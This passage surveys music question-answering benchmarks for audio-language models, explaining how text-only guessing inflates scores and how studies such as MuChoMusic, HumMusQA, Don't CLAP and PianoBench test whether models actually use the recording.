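If a model gives the fiddle in the made-up example a probability of 0.90 and the other three options 0.10 in total, the PI is 0.10. If the alternatives are instead the flute, tin whistle and accordion, the fiddle might get 0.40, which gives a PI of 0.60. A model that assigns equal probability to all four options gives a PI of 0.75.

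Zang and colleagues kept MuChoMusic's recordings, questions and right answers, and replaced only the wrong answers:

1. Give a text-only model, DeepSeek-V3, the question, the right answer and the written description of the recording, and have it produce many plausible wrong answers. Most questions ended up with at least 48.
2. Put three of these at random beside the right answer, and compute how likely a smaller text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, is to choose each option. Keep the most tempting wrong answer.
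3. Repeat until four wrong answers remain.
4. Ask each question four times, leaving out a different wrong answer each time.

For example, one question asks what provides the rhythmic foundation of a piece, and the right answer is "Quick drumming rhythm". The original alternatives were "Vocal harmonies", "Soulful melody" and "Lyrical depth". The new ones include a walking bass line and a tambourine shuffle, and the PI rose from 0.054 to 0.968.

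Across the whole test, the average PI rose from 0.427 to 0.861, and the accuracy of text-only models fell to about chance. The audio models also lost accuracy, but OpenMU now did better than Llama 3 8B. When noise replaced the music, the audio models' accuracy fell to around chance or below. Qwen2-Audio, which had done well on the new version, dropped the most.

The average PI is now higher than the 0.75 of a model with no preference, which means the smaller model tends to find the new wrong answers more likely than the correct one. A program might even score higher by avoiding the most obvious option. DeepSeek-V3 also worked from a description rather than the sound, so some of its "wrong" answers may be true of the recording. The method does not always help, either. For a question whose answer is "Sitar", it replaced a violin, an accordion and the word "Atmospheric" with four less familiar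 plucked instruments. The new question would be harder for many listeners, but the PI fell from 0.609 to 0.422, perhaps because the sitar is by far the best known of the instruments.

*Voices of Civilizations* takes its wrong answers from the properties of other songs in the collection. This method is simpler and does not favour answers that mislead a particular model. The paper reports that two of the models, Qwen and Kimi, score near chance on everything except the questions about language when the music is replaced with noise.

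### Whether a model ignores the recording

The text-only scores show that a model can answer much of MuChoMusic without the audio, but they don't show that any particular audio model relies on the text alone. In the made-up example, a model might recognise the fiddle by its sound even though it could have guessed the answer from the text. To find out, an experimenter has to keep the text and change the sound. If a flute plays the tune in the new recording and is among the options, a model that uses the audio should switch to the flute, while one that relies on the text will still choose the fiddle.

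Most researchers use a cruder intervention and replace the music with noise or silence. Weck, Puentes and colleagues (2026), in *HumMusQA*, did this with 320 questions that three music theory experts wrote about 108 recordings. The experts also answered one another's questions without knowing the intended answers. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Music | Noise | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
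| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.3 | 46.2 | 47.0 |
| Music Flamingo | 58.5 | 42.9 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.9 | 37.8 | 39.8 |

All three models scored at least 15 points lower without the music, which is good evidence that they use it. They still scored well above chance, so even experts can write questions that can be answered from the text alone. One question asks for the name of "a very popular type of synthesizer sound", which points to the "supersaw" because the other options are basic waveforms such as the sine. On the questions that require formal musical training, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.5% with the music and 50.0% from the text alone, but there are only about 55 of these questions.

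Noise and silence can themselves lower a model's score. *When Silence Matters* (2025) found that irrelevant audio disrupts how these models reason about text, and that silence can be as disruptive as synthetic noise. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this, because it scored 42.7% overall with no audio, higher than with either noise or silence. The music added about 13 points compared with text alone, rather than the 18 points measured against replacement audio. The filtering tests on scattering features had a similar problem.

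*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that when noise was gradually added to recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5 kept their accuracy until the noise had as much energy as the recording, then lost it sharply. We would expect this from models that depend on the recording, although louder noise is also more disruptive. These tests covered speech and other sounds, so they are only indirect evidence about music.

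### Changing which answer is right

In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) used an intervention much closer to the one with the fiddle and the flute. They combined separate instrument tracks into 300 pairs of mixes. Instrument A starts five seconds before instrument B in one mix of each pair, and B starts first in the other. They then tested whether a model matches each mix with "A enters before B" or "B enters before A". A model that always prefers the same wording will be right for one mix and wrong for the other, so the preference doesn't raise its average score.

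Qwen2-Audio, a 2024 model, correctly identified which instrument came first 53.7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 49.7% to 57.6%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the model made little or no use of the sound in this task.

On 400 unedited recordings, where the text could help, the same model chose the right description 68.1% of the time with the recordings and 64.4% without them. Cheng and Lerch also compared its individual choices with and without the recording. For the order of entry, the model was right with the recording in 92% of the cases where its text-only choice had been right, but in only 38% of those where it had been wrong. The model often seems to have followed its guess from the text over the sound. For timbre, such as which of two instruments is distorted, the figures were 65% and 62%, so the guess made hardly any difference.

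A model can thus depend heavily on the text for one property and very little for another, so a single label such as "ignores the audio" would be wrong for Qwen2-Audio. One weakness of the comparison is that the task also changed, since the model judged one description at a time with audio but chose between two without it. The edited mixes, in which an instrument is silent and then suddenly enters, may also be unlike the recordings the model was trained on.

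Answering from general knowledge is sometimes reasonable. A person who hears a muffled recording of a reel may guess that the melody is probably on a fiddle, and a user may be happy with a model that does the same. It becomes a fault when the recording clearly contains a flute and the model still answers "fiddle", or when someone treats the test score as a measure of how well the model uses the audio.

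### Models of 2026

Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues (2026), in *PianoBench*, tested much newer models with 250 questions about piano passages of 2 to 20 seconds. The questions come from what teachers say in instructional videos. Each model answered without any music and, where it could, with the piano recording and with the notes written out as text, which gives the pitch, loudness, start and length of each. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent:

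| Model | No music | Piano recording | Notes as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 80.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0 | 63.2 | 57.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8 | 55.6 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0 | 64.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen 3 Omni (thinking) | 42.4 | 46.8 | 47.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B (thinking) | 44.8 | 45.2 | 58.4 |
| Inkling | 47.2 | 46.8 | 66.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 42 more questions correctly with the recording than without it, a gain of 16.8 points. The models that anyone can download, which include the last three in the table, gained at most 6.0 points, and some did slightly worse with sound than without. The 6.0-point gain came with a synthesised version of the piano. With only 250 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so a gain of one or two points may be luck.

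The scores with written notes show that most of the questions can be answered, so the low gains from recordings have another cause. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Bradshaw and colleagues tested only on text, rose from 56.8% without music to 93.2% with the notes. Inkling gained 19 points from the notes but nothing from the recording, so it could work out many of the answers but apparently could not get the information it needed from the sound.

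Even Inkling could get some information from recordings. Before the test, Bradshaw and colleagues asked each audio model what was in several other clips, and all of them identified a piano. A model can therefore recognize a piano in a recording even when the audio doesn't improve its answers about what the piano plays.

High scores on older tests do not guarantee a high score on PianoBench. *Music Flamingo* (2025) claims the best results on more than ten benchmarks and describes progress towards "layered, human-like perception of songs". The model scored 42.4% on PianoBench with the piano recordings, less than most of the other models scored without music. Bradshaw and colleagues could not measure its score without music because it did not reliably follow instructions when given only text.

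Questions generated from scores are another way to reduce guessing. For *Music I Care About*, Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) wrote a program that reads a piece's notation and generates questions, such as how many times the note F occurs in the alto part. They tested eight models with recordings, sheet music and text notation of chorales. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.0% overall and the others scored between 39.3% and 46.3%, compared with 20% for guessing among five options. Two smaller Gemini models did clearly worse when the researchers removed the music or replaced it with noise, but still beat chance.

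### Whether the gap has grown

The gap between hearing and not hearing depends on the questions as well as the model, so comparing an old model on one test with a new model on another shows very little. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran eight models on the same three tests, with and without sound, including three generations from one family. The tests cover speech and everyday sounds as well as music. Each cell gives the accuracy with audio, the accuracy without it, and the difference:

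| Test | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni (instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 63.9 − 38.3 = 25.6 | 74.8 − 48.7 = 26.1 | 77.4 − 56.6 = 20.8 |
| MMAR | 46.3 − 26.0 = 20.3 | 63.9 − 41.3 = 22.6 | 69.7 − 44.1 = 25.6 |
| MMAU-Pro | 44.8 − 31.4 = 13.4 | 57.7 − 39.3 = 18.4 | 59.5 − 43.2 = 16.3 |

From the first generation to the last, the gap between scores with and without audio shrank by about five points on MMAU but grew by about five on MMAR and three on MMAU-Pro. The scores without audio rose by 12 to 18 points, so a large part of the improvement in the headline scores did not depend on better use of the audio.

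Foo and colleagues emphasise that, averaged over the eight models, accuracy without audio was between 60% and 72% of accuracy with it. These ratios overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. On the music questions in MMAU, the models averaged 65.9% with audio and 47.1% without, a ratio of 71%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing lowers the ratio to 54%, so the models could still achieve more than half of their above-chance accuracy from the text alone.

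They also report that only 3% to 4% of the questions that needed audio needed the whole clip. They count a fragment as sufficient if the model answers correctly from any one of several fragments. This rule is generous, because a model guessing among four options would be right at least once in five tries 76% of the time. The average scores are more reliable. With half of each clip, the models answered 64.6% of the MMAU music questions correctly, barely less than with the full clips.

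On PianoBench, the gain from hearing the recordings does not grow steadily with newer models either. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash gained only 4.8 and 2.0 points, compared with 16.8 for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the Flash models belong to a cheaper line. A clear test of whether newer models make more use of the sound in music would run several generations of comparable models on the same questions, with the sound changed so that the right answer changes too.
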